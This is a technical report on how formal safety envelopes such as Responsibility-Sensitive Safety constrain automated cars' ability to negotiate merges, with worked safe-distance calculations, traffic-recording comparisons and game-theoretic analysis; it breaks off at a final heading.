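# How formal safety envelopes can prevent agents from negotiating and cooperating

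## What a safety envelope guarantees and how agents negotiate without words

A formal safety envelope is a limit on what an automated agent may do, together with a proof that a defined harm cannot happen while the agent keeps to the limit and certain assumptions hold. Engineers use these envelopes for self-driving cars, drones and walking robots. An envelope can cause trouble when two agents want the same space at the same time, because people mostly settle who goes first by how they move, and the envelope restricts how an agent moves.

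An automated car is in a lane that ends a few hundred metres ahead, and the neighbouring lane has no gap long enough to enter unless somebody slows down. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) examines a harder version, the double merge, in which cars enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and some of them have to cross over. A car that does not cross in time ends up on the wrong side of the intersection. In the paper's example, the car travels at about 60 kilometres an hour and starts preparing 300 metres before a merge area 100 metres long, so it has about 25 seconds to prepare and merge. A human driver would use that time to edge towards the lane mark and watch whether the car behind makes room. The automated car can do the same only as far as its safety envelope allows.

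This car's safety envelope is the set of positions and speeds, for itself and its neighbours, that a formal model classifies as safe. The guarantee is a proof that no collision will follow as long as the stated assumptions hold. Some assumptions concern the car itself, such as that its brakes work. The ones that matter for negotiation are behavioural assumptions about what other road users will do, such as how hard the car ahead can brake.

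Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2016 that training a car by trial and error, with a penalty for every crash, fails for rare events. Suppose a crash has probability *p* and is penalised *r* points, while every other outcome scores between −1 and 1. The crash lowers the average score by only *pr*, so the penalty deters the learner only if *r* is much larger than 1/*p*. If *p* is one in a billion, *r* has to exceed a billion. The variance of the score then grows roughly as *pr*², which is larger than *r*, and a learner can learn very little from scores that noisy. They proposed that a learned component choose the car's aims and an unlearned component with hard constraints plan its path. Most designs with a formal guarantee have some version of this split.

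### How a safety filter works

The part that enforces the envelope is the safety filter. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, researchers usually call it a shield. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, describe it as a fallback policy that serves only to avoid failure, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and a scheme for replacing actions that do not pass. In the merging car, one cycle might run like this:

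1. The planner proposes an action, say to drift half a metre towards the next lane and speed up slightly.
2. The filter predicts what happens if the car does this for a tenth of a second and then switches to its fallback, which here means braking and steering back to the middle of its own lane.
3. The filter checks that the car stays clear of the others throughout, for every behaviour that the assumptions allow, and that it finishes in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in its own lane.
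4. If the check succeeds, the planner's action goes ahead. If it fails, the filter substitutes the fallback or some other action that passes.

The guarantee follows by induction, because the car begins with a working fallback and every action the filter allows leaves it with another.

A filter's permissiveness is how much it leaves to the planner. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares filters by the set of states in which each one passes on the planner's command unchanged. The paper also identifies a source of strictness unrelated to bad drivers. A filter of this type checks the safety of the fallback rather than the plan, so it can reject a safe plan. A merging car might be able to accelerate cleanly into a gap but be unable, for half a second partway through, to brake back into its own lane. Model predictive shielding, one of the designs reviewed, tests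 a single switch to the fallback at the next update, and would stop the car there. Another design, gatekeeper, searches for the latest moment at which the switch would still work, so it can let the car through if a fallback exists after the manoeuvre. Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper leaves the planner alone wherever model predictive shielding does, and it may do so in other states too. The drawback in traffic is that looking further ahead requires the filter to predict the neighbours' movements for longer.

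Bajcsy and Fisac note that the guarantee holds for any fallback whose success the monitor can predict, but that a weak fallback forces the filter to intervene often. A car that can only brake in a straight line has fewer ways to avoid a collision than one that can also steer, so its filter has to intervene earlier.

### Three families of envelope

Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving systems, created Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a model of safe distances and required responses. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives it a tidier logical form, in which each rule pairs a condition with a proper response. The car can check the condition immediately from present positions and speeds. The response is a control strategy, typically braking to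 a halt. One has to prove that if the condition holds now and the car carries out the response from now on, it will not collide. When one car follows another, the condition is a minimum distance, calculated from the two speeds, the reaction time and the braking rates.

A control barrier function assigns a number to every state, positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast this number can fall, and the limit tightens as the number approaches zero. Among the actions that respect the limit, the filter chooses the one closest to what the planner proposed. Its corrections therefore increase gradually as the car nears the edge, with no sudden takeover.

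Reachability analysis works backwards from a collision to find every state from which other agents could force a crash whatever the car does. The safety envelope is the set of all remaining states. Bajcsy and Fisac present this as a game against a virtual adversary who always chooses the worst human behaviour that the assumptions permit. This gives the largest envelope possible under those assumptions, and a filter built on it can wait until the last possible moment to override the planner.

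*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) describes two drawbacks of that approach, although it seems the obvious choice for an agent that needs room to negotiate. The override is abrupt, and the exact computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A control barrier function intervenes more smoothly but generally protects a smaller set of states, so it rules out some safe ones. Neither drawback makes the approach unusable, but both show that an envelope can be tighter than safety requires for reasons of computation or comfort.

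### What the guarantee takes for granted

No method in any of these families protects a car against everything that others might do, so every safety proof has to exclude some possibilities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with other cars on all sides. If one of them swerves into it, nothing it does can help, and a car that always had to avoid that position would have to stay in the parking lot. Hasuo makes the same point with a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly.

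The designer decides how much behaviour the guarantee excludes. The theorem of Bajcsy and Fisac covers any human behaviour within a bound, which can be set anywhere from every action a person could take to the actions of a reasonably careful person. In RSS, the designer makes the same choice by setting parameters. If the car ahead is assumed to be able to brake at an unlimited rate, the following car must treat it as already stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. Assuming gentle braking lets traffic flow, but the proof no longer applies if somebody brakes harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a trade-off between soundness and usefulness and want regulators to set the values.

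The safest setting is the pessimistic one. Bajcsy and Fisac report that designers without good models of people have traditionally chosen it, which often makes the machine too cautious even in ordinary encounters. Hardly any gap in dense traffic is usable if the merging car has to assume that the driver behind may accelerate hard at any moment, but many are usable if it can assume that this driver will brake moderately for a car that enters at an adequate distance.

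### The rules of RSS and its idea of responsibility

RSS deserves a closer look because its authors had this problem in mind from the start. They took as their model the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. Their interpretation of that duty had to agree with how people understand it, lead to driving that is agile enough to be useful, and be open to efficient verification. It begins with five common-sense rules, here reworded except for the third:

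1. Do not hit the car ahead.
2. When changing lanes, never move recklessly into the path of another car.
3. Right-of-way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care wherever the view is blocked or restricted.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

RSS uses these rules to guarantee that a car will not *cause* a collision, but not that it will never be in one. When two cars come too close, the model prescribes a proper response for each, and a car that fails to make it is responsible for what follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every car responds properly, there are no collisions. Hasuo compares the rules to contracts, since each driver must keep them and may rely on the others to keep them too.

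The model applies this reasoning to one pair of cars at a time, which keeps the computation manageable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that the pairwise view holds a car responsible for too little. They translated part of RSS into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and derived that RSS permits a car to knowingly help cause an accident between two others, for instance by braking repeatedly until two cars behind it collide.

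The third rule matters most for negotiation. The formal definitions do not always require a merging car to wait for an invitation, although the rule alone seems to. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, if there is enough distance to do so, because having priority does not entitle a driver to hit a car that is already there. A car without priority at a T-junction may pull out as long as the car with priority can stop in time, a provision that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider crucial in dense traffic. They explicitly reject the interpretation that a careful car never affects anyone else. A car that followed this interpretation would change lanes only when no other driver had to cooperate, and it would block traffic.

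So RSS does allow a car to make others slow down, but it is less clear whether its rules together are enough to keep traffic moving. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas observe that if everybody refrains from taking the right-of-way and nobody gives it, traffic comes to a standstill. They add a requirement that some car receives it, and they find that this obligation falls on the drivers as a group, not on any particular driver. A safety filter sits in a single car, so it can enforce that car's duty to hold back but cannot fulfill a duty that belongs to the group.

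### Bargaining by movement

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defined tacit bargaining as bargaining in which communication is incomplete or impossible, and gave jockeying in a traffic jam as one example. This report uses the term implicit bargaining to mean settling who goes first by movement and timing, without words or messages. Schelling illustrated the structure with a game in which two people choose heads or tails without talking. If both choose heads, one gets three dollars and the other two; if both choose tails, the amounts are reversed; if they differ, neither gets anything. Each player prefers a different agreement, but both prefer either agreement to none. Two drivers at a merge are in much the same position, except that they can watch each other and adjust as they go.

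*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates a negotiation carried out entirely with the accelerator. About two seconds into the run, an automated car on a ramp makes an offer by accelerating to claim the space in front of another car. After a reaction delay of half a second, that car refuses by accelerating too. The automated car revises its estimate of the other's driving style, gives up on that gap, and makes a new offer to a more conservative driver further back, ahead of whom it merges.

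An agent is assertive when it claims priority with a movement that works only if the other agent adjusts. The double-merge planner that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built in 2016 can do this. When it wants to change lanes and cannot yet go, it can either stay where it is or "push" by aiming for the mark between the two lanes. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) gives another example, in which a selfish car immediately turns left across the path of an oncoming human driver, who has to brake. A courteous car waits in the middle of the intersection until the human has passed.

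Signalling means acting so that others can infer what one intends to do. In the ramp simulation, the other car's burst of speed was a signal because it let the automated car infer that this driver would not yield. Assertive movements are often signals, but a driver can also signal without claiming anything, for example by slowing down well before a junction to show that the other driver may go first.

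An agent can also learn things by moving that it would not learn by watching. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated motorway on which an automated car has to find out how fast a human driver wants to go. A passive observer grew more and more confident in the wrong answer, 19.86 metres per second, because the human had shown no sign of wanting to go faster. An automated car that probed the driver's wishes and then opened a gap into the faster lane raised the human's speed by about 20 percent. If an envelope forbids the probing manoeuvre, the agent cannot get the information it would have revealed.

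Some claims to priority are unacceptable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas separate assertive driving, which tries to obtain the right-of-way politely, from aggressive driving, and they say the difference depends on what a particular society accepts. In their reading of RSS, a car has an *obligation* to avoid aggressive driving and a *permission* to drive assertively. Because assertive driving is permitted but not required, a car that always yields breaks no rule.

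The lane changes in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* suggest that the difference is gradual. The selfish car enters with a small gap and makes the human brake hard, a more courteous one leaves a larger gap so the human doesn't have to brake hard, and the most courteous one leaves enough room for the human to keep the same speed. An envelope needs a sharp cutoff somewhere on that scale. RSS puts it roughly where the driver behind could still stop in time with ordinary braking after a normal reaction, even if the car that moved in braked hard. What counts as ordinary or normal is a judgement about how much inconvenience one driver may impose on another, which physics cannot settle, and people in Naples and Oslo might well judge it differently.

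### Three ways for a negotiation to fail

The question is when a safety envelope keeps an agent from reaching an agreement that it could otherwise have reached safely. Seeing a car stopped at the end of its lane with its indicator on is not enough to tell whether this has happened, because at least three different faults lead to the same behavior.

The envelope may be too strict, forbidding more than its assumptions require. For example, a filter might reject a sound plan because the fallback would fail for half a second. A more permissive filter with the same assumptions and planner should fix this.

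The filter's model of other drivers may be wrong. If drivers usually make room but the model says they never do, the car will be too cautious, even when the filter is as permissive as the model allows. Improving the filter does not help, and only observation of actual drivers can reveal the error. If the model instead overstates drivers' courtesy, the car can negotiate freely, but its safety proof does not cover the drivers it meets.

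Or the planner beneath the filter may be poor, and never propose edging forward even when the envelope would allow it. Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021), in *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, provide some evidence that this happens. They kept the safety constraints in a low-level planner and trained a separate layer to choose how that planner operates. The trained layer recognised cooperative drivers from their recent movements and merged faster and more comfortably, still without collisions. The constraints therefore did not cause all of the delay in their merges.

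*Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) goes further and has cars negotiate *through* control barrier functions. The simulated cars merge without a fixed order or priority, and they avoid deadlock, the state in which every agent is safe but none can proceed. Traffic flowed better than under a first-come, first-served rule. This is a good counterexample to the idea that envelopes and negotiation are incompatible in principle. It is weaker evidence about the car at the end of its lane, because connected automated cars can follow a common procedure that the human drivers next to that car don't know.

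Telling the three faults apart takes experiments that change one part and hold the others fixed. Counting the filter's interventions is not enough. Oh and colleagues describe planners that predict these interventions and avoid triggering them. Under a strict filter, such a planner could stop proposing assertive moves altogether. The log would then show almost no interventions, even though the envelope was the reason the car never merged.

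## How much room the envelope leaves in traffic

The car at the end of its lane needs a gap, and RSS uses a formula to set how long that gap must be. If drivers often leave gaps that long, the safety envelope hardly restricts the car. If they seldom do, the car has to wait or get another driver to make room, however good its planner is.

### The safe-distance formula

RSS begins with two cars in one lane and a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car keeps accelerating for its whole response time, then brakes at only the minimum rate the model requires until it stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the distance between them safe if the cars still do not touch. The shortest such distance is

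$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time. The rear car must then brake at $b_r$ or more, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car keeps moving while it slows down.

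Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for software that controls physical motion. They proved that two cars driving in the same direction never collide if they start at a safe distance and respond as RSS requires. The formula gives the shortest safe distance, since at any shorter distance the worst case ends in a crash. If the distance looks excessive, the reason must be the numbers put into the formula.

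German traffic law already similarly requires drivers to be able to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a decision system for automated cars that uses a large language model, checks plans against a formal version of this rule. Its formula has the same terms as the RSS one, except that the rear car does not accelerate during the response time.

### One merge, worked through

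Suppose that all cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), that they may accelerate at 2 m/s² during the response time, and that the car in front may brake at 8 m/s². The human driver behind the gap responds in one second and brakes at 4 m/s². Hasuo quotes the same acceleration and braking values as a published example. Once the automated car has merged, it is the front car for this driver, so the distance behind it has to be

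30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 metres.

More than half of this distance, about 56 metres, comes from assuming that the human driver brakes half as hard as the car ahead. The one-second response time adds 30 metres, and the possibility that the driver is speeding up adds the remaining 16.5 metres.

The automated car also has to keep its distance from the car ahead. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 39 metres. Adding this and 5 metres for the car itself brings the total gap to about 147 metres, or 4.9 seconds of driving.

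If we assume the human also brakes at 6 m/s², the distance behind falls to 60 metres and the whole gap to about 104 metres, or 3.5 seconds. The 43-metre reduction comes entirely from the changed behavioural assumption, since the cars and the road are the same.

An automated car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs only 11 metres in front of it, but the gap it needs is still 119 metres because the driver behind reacts no faster. The gap is also a problem in slow, dense traffic, where drivers most need to negotiate. At 10 metres per second, the original assumptions give a gap of 37 metres, more than seven car lengths.

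Cautious designers can easily end up with much longer gaps. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, from the documentation for an open-source RSS library, suggests a response time of two seconds for humans and one for the automated car. It takes its braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² from a rule of thumb in German driving schools and allows 3.5 m/s² of acceleration during the response time. At motorway speed, these values produce a gap of about 303 metres.

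| Human behind | Automated car | Distance behind | Distance ahead | Gap with a 5 m car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 103 m | 39 m | 147 m (4.9 s) |
| 1 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 60 m | 39 m | 104 m (3.5 s) |
| 1 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 0.3 s, brakes at 8 m/s² | 103 m | 11 m | 119 m (4.0 s) |
| Intel: 2 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 1 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 182 m | 116 m | 303 m (10.1 s) |

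Intel offers its values as a conservative starting point and acknowledges that a wide spread between the lowest and highest braking rates makes driving in dense traffic impossible. One remedy it proposes is to assume that nobody accelerates beyond the speed limit. If everyone in the example already drives at the limit, this shortens the gap to a little over 200 metres.

### Does the formula apply to cutting in?

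The formula describes cars already in the same lane, so RSS has separate rules for a car that is still merging. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, a condition that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) retains. The required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last.

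Cars in neighbouring lanes are often closer lengthwise than the safe distance, which doesn't matter while they stay in their lanes. If one of them then moves sideways until the sideways distance is also unsafe, it must stop moving sideways, and the other car may drive on as before. If the distances ahead and behind are both long enough, the sideways movement creates no dangerous situation and the car can complete its merge. From then on, the driver behind is responsible for braking. The merging car needs both distances at the same moment, so they should be added together. Where two roads with different shapes join, as at a slip road, the paper compares the same pair of braking manoeuvres. Cars on the main road have priority, but this does not lengthen the required distance.

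These rules leave some room for signalling. With Intel's values for sideways movement, two cars side by side have to stay about 73 centimetres apart. Cars 2 metres wide, centred in 3-metre lanes, are a metre apart, so the automated car can shift about 27 centimetres towards its neighbour. In lanes half a metre wider, it could shift about 78 centimetres, which other drivers would almost certainly notice.

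A car that passes this limit must stop moving sideways, but the basic rule does not require it to retreat. RSS therefore permits a kind of implicit bargaining, in which the car stays near the lane marking with its indicator on and waits for the driver behind to drop back. But the other driver has to concede a lot of room, because under the original assumptions the car may not continue until there are 103 metres behind it.

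### The price of a shorter gap

The assumption that gives 104 metres can lead to a crash even if the proof is correct, because a human driver may not brake as hard as the proof assumes. Suppose the automated car merges 60 metres ahead of a human driver, relying on that driver to brake at 6 m/s². The automated car then has to brake at 8 m/s². If the human holds a steady speed for one second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², the human's car hits the automated one at about 14 metres per second, or 52 kilometres an hour.

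This is the trade-off between soundness and usefulness that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, and it also works in the other direction. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². Assuming the car in front can brake that hard, rather than at 8 m/s², makes the model sounder but lengthens the gap in the original example from 147 to 184 metres.

Road conditions make the choice harder. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, compare the safe following distance on an icy hill with the one on flat, dry pavement. They argue that few people would want to use a car that always kept the worst-case distance. They propose dividing the conditions into small regions and proving safety separately in each. This helps a car on a dry road if it can reliably tell which region it is in. It does not help with differences between drivers on the same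 road, such as how quickly the person behind will react, which the automated car cannot measure.

RSS can be stricter than the rule that a car must never affect anyone else, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject as over-cautious. A merging car that already matches the speed of the traffic can enter any gap it physically fits into without disturbing anyone, but RSS requires a gap of 147 metres.

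The order reverses for a car that has stopped at the end of its lane. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it takes 15 seconds to reach the traffic's speed of 30 metres per second, and the traffic gains 225 metres on it in that time. A rule against affecting anyone would require a gap of at least 225 metres behind the car. RSS requires 159 metres, because it lets the car rely on the approaching driver to brake. Being allowed to affect other people therefore helps slow cars more than cars that merge at the speed of the traffic.

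Elsewhere, the paper rejects a rule that would make a car travelling at 30 metres per second keep 45 metres from the one ahead, in case a stationary vehicle is hidden in front of it. It considers the rule unrealistic because motorway drivers commonly keep much less. As a rough test, the 39 metres that the automated car needs in the worked merge are close to the rejected 45, and the 103 metres it has to leave for the human are more than twice as long.

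Intel's fact sheet *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)* promotes the model as a way to drive assertively but safely, right up to a precisely defined line. The line is precise, but whether a car can be assertive without crossing it depends on the model's parameters, which the fact sheet describes as adjustable for different countries and situations.

### Comparing the envelope with recorded traffic

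A common objection to safe distances is that other drivers don't respect them. If an automated car leaves a safe gap, the argument goes, another driver takes it, the car drops back to restore the distance, and the next driver cuts in, so the gap creates the danger it should prevent. Althoff and Lösch tested this objection in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using 2005 recordings from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme in the United States. Cameras had logged the positions of 6,101 vehicles on US Highway 101 and 2,442 on Lankershim Boulevard every tenth of a second during the morning peak.

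Althoff and Lösch calculated the safe distance for each following vehicle from the same recorded movements, first with a human response time of 2 seconds and then with a machine's 0.3 seconds. Excluding data points where the distance was more than five times the safe one, human drivers were too close in 61 percent of cases on the highway and 52 percent on the boulevard. With the machine's response time, the shares fell to 1 and 3 percent.

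The researchers concluded that an automated car could keep a safe distance without leaving an unusually large gap, so it would not attract extra cut-ins. Other drivers would still cut in sometimes, and some drivers in the recordings moved into gaps that were already too short. Just after a lane change on the highway, the vehicle behind was too close for human reactions in 79 percent of cases and too close for a machine's in 14 percent. On the boulevard, the shares were 48 and 11 percent.

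This is good evidence about an automated car that follows others, but much weaker evidence about one that has to merge. When the automated car cuts in, the response time that matters is that of the human driver behind it. An automated car bound by the 2-second standard would have had to pass up 79 percent of the lane changes counted on the highway.

Althoff and Lösch also assumed that all vehicles on the same road can brake equally hard, at 8 m/s², because tyre friction limits them all similarly. At equal speeds, the braking terms then cancel, and the safe distance is just speed multiplied by response time. With a machine's response time, that distance is 9 metres at 30 metres per second. For the same speed and response time, RSS gives 70 metres if the follower's guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s², and 11 metres if it is 8 m/s². Their favourable result therefore carries over to RSS only for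 an automated car with guaranteed hard braking.

German motorways show a similar pattern. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), a drone study by UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, treated time gaps under two seconds as critical. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in kilometres an hour. At 108 kilometres an hour that is 54 metres, or 1.8 seconds. In the left-hand lane of two-lane stretches, more than 60 percent of gaps were under two seconds, and 28 percent were under one.

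The study's slip-road figures are the closest match to the merging car. In up to 53 percent of entries, drivers moved into a gap shorter than 100 metres. The worked merge, at 108 kilometres an hour, requires a gap of 147 metres, or 104 under the looser assumption. Traffic in the right-hand lane may well be slower, but at 90 kilometres an hour the required gaps are still 113 and 83 metres. A car that had to wait for the longer gap could not have merged where many of these drivers did. However, UDV filmed only five junctions and warns against generalising from them.

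RSS need not be far stricter than what driving instructors teach. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways, with parameters that roughly reproduce the half-the-speed rule taught in German driving schools. A response time of 0.6 seconds and a minimum braking rate of 6 m/s² give a gap of about 53 metres at 108 kilometres an hour. A large share of drivers keep a shorter gap than the rule recommends.

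Ahn and Kim, in *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network*, also used highD and derived a new distance formula from the drivers' behavior. It gives shorter distances than RSS, and they present it as a way to soften the trade-off between safety and traffic flow. Their data don't fully support this claim, because the formula reproduces the habits of drivers who didn't crash during the drone recordings. They also don't prove that its distances are safe when the car in front brakes hard.

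Another approach keeps the RSS formula and fits its parameters to traffic. Elli (2021), in *AV Safety Metrics*, used recordings of more than 30,000 vehicles on Los Angeles freeways. She searched for the parameter values that brought the RSS distance closest to the distances people kept, with constraints to separate ordinary following from hard braking. The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds, which she then replaced with 0.5 seconds for an automated car. An envelope fitted this way resembles normal driving by design, so a low rate of violations afterwards is weak evidence of safety.

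No single percentage therefore describes how often people break the envelope. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, by Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, found that violations were not frequent in the traffic data it examined, with its chosen parameters. That result and the 61 percent on Highway 101 can both be correct.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts how vehicles will move, estimates the parameters for each scene. It infers limits on acceleration and braking from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles, partly to avoid excessive caution. This is attractive for a merging car, because a driver who has already eased off looks different from one who is closing in. But it is a risky basis for a guarantee, because most drivers have not braked hard in the last few seconds, and their recent movements therefore reveal little about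 how hard they can brake.

### What recordings cannot settle

A driver who follows one second behind another car may be reckless, lucky so far, or skilled, perhaps at reading brake lights several cars ahead, which the two-car formula doesn't account for. Drone footage can't distinguish these possibilities unless something goes wrong, which is rare. In Elli's recordings, braking at 4 m/s² or more made up only 0.15 percent of cases, while the RSS distance is designed for braking at twice that rate.

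Recordings of this kind can show how drivers normally behave, but larger samples would not help much in estimating how often that behavior kills someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal crashes at about one per million hours of human driving. The 8,543 vehicles in the NGSIM recordings would add up to only about 142 hours of driving, even if each had stayed in view for a full minute.

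The evidence from crash records is mixed. According to UDV, insufficient distance accounted for about 30 percent of the driving errors police recorded on German motorways in 2022, more than any other error, so some drivers who break the envelope clearly lack the skill to do so safely. But in the left-hand lane of three-lane stretches, short time gaps were more common at the comparison sites than at the accident black spots (52 versus 43 percent). The study also found no direct effect of lane changes on crashes, although it could not rule out an indirect one, such as a chain of braking that leads to a collision further back.

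It is also impossible to tell from a measured gap whether the driver behind had agreed to it. A driver who has seen the indicator, lifted off the accelerator and is ready to brake is safer at 40 metres than one who has noticed nothing, but both count as the same violation. The speeds give a partial clue. When drivers entered from a slip road into a gap under 100 metres, the vehicle behind was still travelling faster in at least 60 percent of cases, and by 20 kilometres an hour or more in 15 percent. Many of the entering drivers evidently moved first and relied on the driver behind to slow down.

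## What game theory predicts when one side must always give way

A driver who moves into a short gap is betting that the driver behind would rather brake than crash. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the dare in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A safety envelope changes the bet when the merging car is automated, because the driver behind may know in advance that the automated car will be the one to brake.

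### Chicken at a narrow gap

Two cars meet where the road is wide enough for only one. Each driver can go or wait. Each driver gets 1 for going first and 0 for waiting. If both go, they crash and each loses 100.

| | The other waits | The other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | −100 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

In an equilibrium, neither driver would gain by changing their choice alone. If the first driver goes, the second gets 0 by waiting and −100 by going. If the second waits, the first gets 1 by going and 0 by waiting. So "first goes, second waits" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Both are good outcomes, but each driver prefers the one in which they go.

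There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Suppose the other driver goes with probability *p*. Going then earns (1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 1 − 101*p* on average, and waiting earns 0. These are equal when *p* = 1/101, so if each driver goes with that probability, neither can do better by changing strategy. This is a poor way to share a road. Both drivers wait in about 98 percent of rounds. If they try again after every double wait, somebody goes after about 51 rounds on average, and one encounter in 201 ends in a crash. The crashes cancel the gain from going first, so both drivers average 0.

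### A car that never goes first

Now suppose that one car never goes unless the other has yielded, and that the other driver knows this. Going earns the other driver 1 without risk and waiting earns 0, so the best reply is to go every time.

For a single encounter, this is a good result. Nobody crashes, one car gets through, and the yielding car scores 0, the same as its average in the mixed equilibrium. Always yielding becomes a problem when encounters repeat. If drivers took turns, each side would go first half the time, but a car that always yields at the end of its lane has to wait for the whole stream of traffic to pass.

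Two cars that follow this rule each wait for the other to yield, so on a real road they deadlock. Letting each car treat the other's waiting as yielding may not help, because both could then start at the same moment, see each other move, and stop again.

The other driver does better to wait if they think the automated car will go with a probability above 1/101. A reputation for going once in fifty encounters would be enough to make them wait, but a guarantee against collisions rules out that reputation.

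Few envelopes require an agent to give way in every case, however. A car that stops for anything in its path can still move into someone else's path first. RSS lets a merging car do this once the driver behind is 103 metres back. A driver who wants to keep it out therefore only needs to stay closer than that, as drivers in dense traffic already do.

### Schelling on commitment

A driver can secure the equilibrium they prefer by making themselves unable to yield. Schelling developed this idea in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. He presents it as the paradox that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. If one driver speeds up until they cannot stop, and the other notices, the other has to yield. Schelling uses a legal term to describe this, saying the first driver leaves the other with the "last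 clear chance" to prevent the accident.

The tactic fails if the other driver doesn't notice it, and it ends in a crash if both drivers use it at once. Schelling compares the second case to two people bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. A visible way out also weakens a commitment, because the opponent expects the committed side to take it.

Threats are harder to make credible. A driver may threaten to bump any car that doesn't yield, but once a car has failed to yield, bumping it would hurt the driver who made the threat and gain nothing. Schelling suggests breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first few shows that the rest will follow.

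A car that must always be able to stop has the last chance to avoid a collision in every encounter, so anyone who knows about its safety envelope can leave it to the car to give way. The car cannot commit itself to going, and it cannot credibly threaten to go, because its safety proof is public evidence that it would not carry out the threat.

The envelope is a commitment of the kind Schelling calls a promise. Corporations benefit from the "right" to be sued, he points out, because nobody would lend to a company that could not bind itself to repay. Similarly, a pedestrian who would never step out in front of a human driver might trust a car that is guaranteed not to hit them, which is useful when the car is yielding. But a driver can promise to stop only for people who wait their turn, while a guarantee against collisions also has to cover people who push in.

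### Millard-Ball's pedestrians

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to examine how such a promise would affect city streets. He observes that pedestrians today nearly always yield to cars, even where they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and cannot rule out that the driver is distracted or drunk. In his summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he adds that one good way to win at chicken is to behave like a sociopath who would rather die than lose. A few bad drivers therefore have the same effect as the 1-in-101 chance in the simple game, and careful drivers benefit from the caution they create.

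Automated cars remove that chance. Millard-Ball assumes that the cars obey the law, avoid risks and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted, that pedestrians know this, and that the cars have enough distance to detect a pedestrian and brake. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, the pedestrian in the model yielded to a conventional car but crossed ahead of a self-driving one.

Millard-Ball expects this to make cars slow in dense city centres. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as writing that, for a passenger, it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children". Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give the streets over to pedestrians and make cars drop people off at the edge of the centre. Millard-Ball does not treat the second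 option as a failure. Pedestrians already have priority at some crossings, and it's odd to call it exploitation when they finally use that priority.

Millard-Ball also predicts that automated cars may cut in front of one another, because each can rely on the other to brake. His cars brake for whatever is in front of them but are otherwise free to push in, so this prediction is compatible with the result that two yielding cars both wait. That result assumes cars that never go first, which would jam a junction by always giving way, whereas Millard-Ball's cars could jam it by pushing in too often.

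### Sequential chicken

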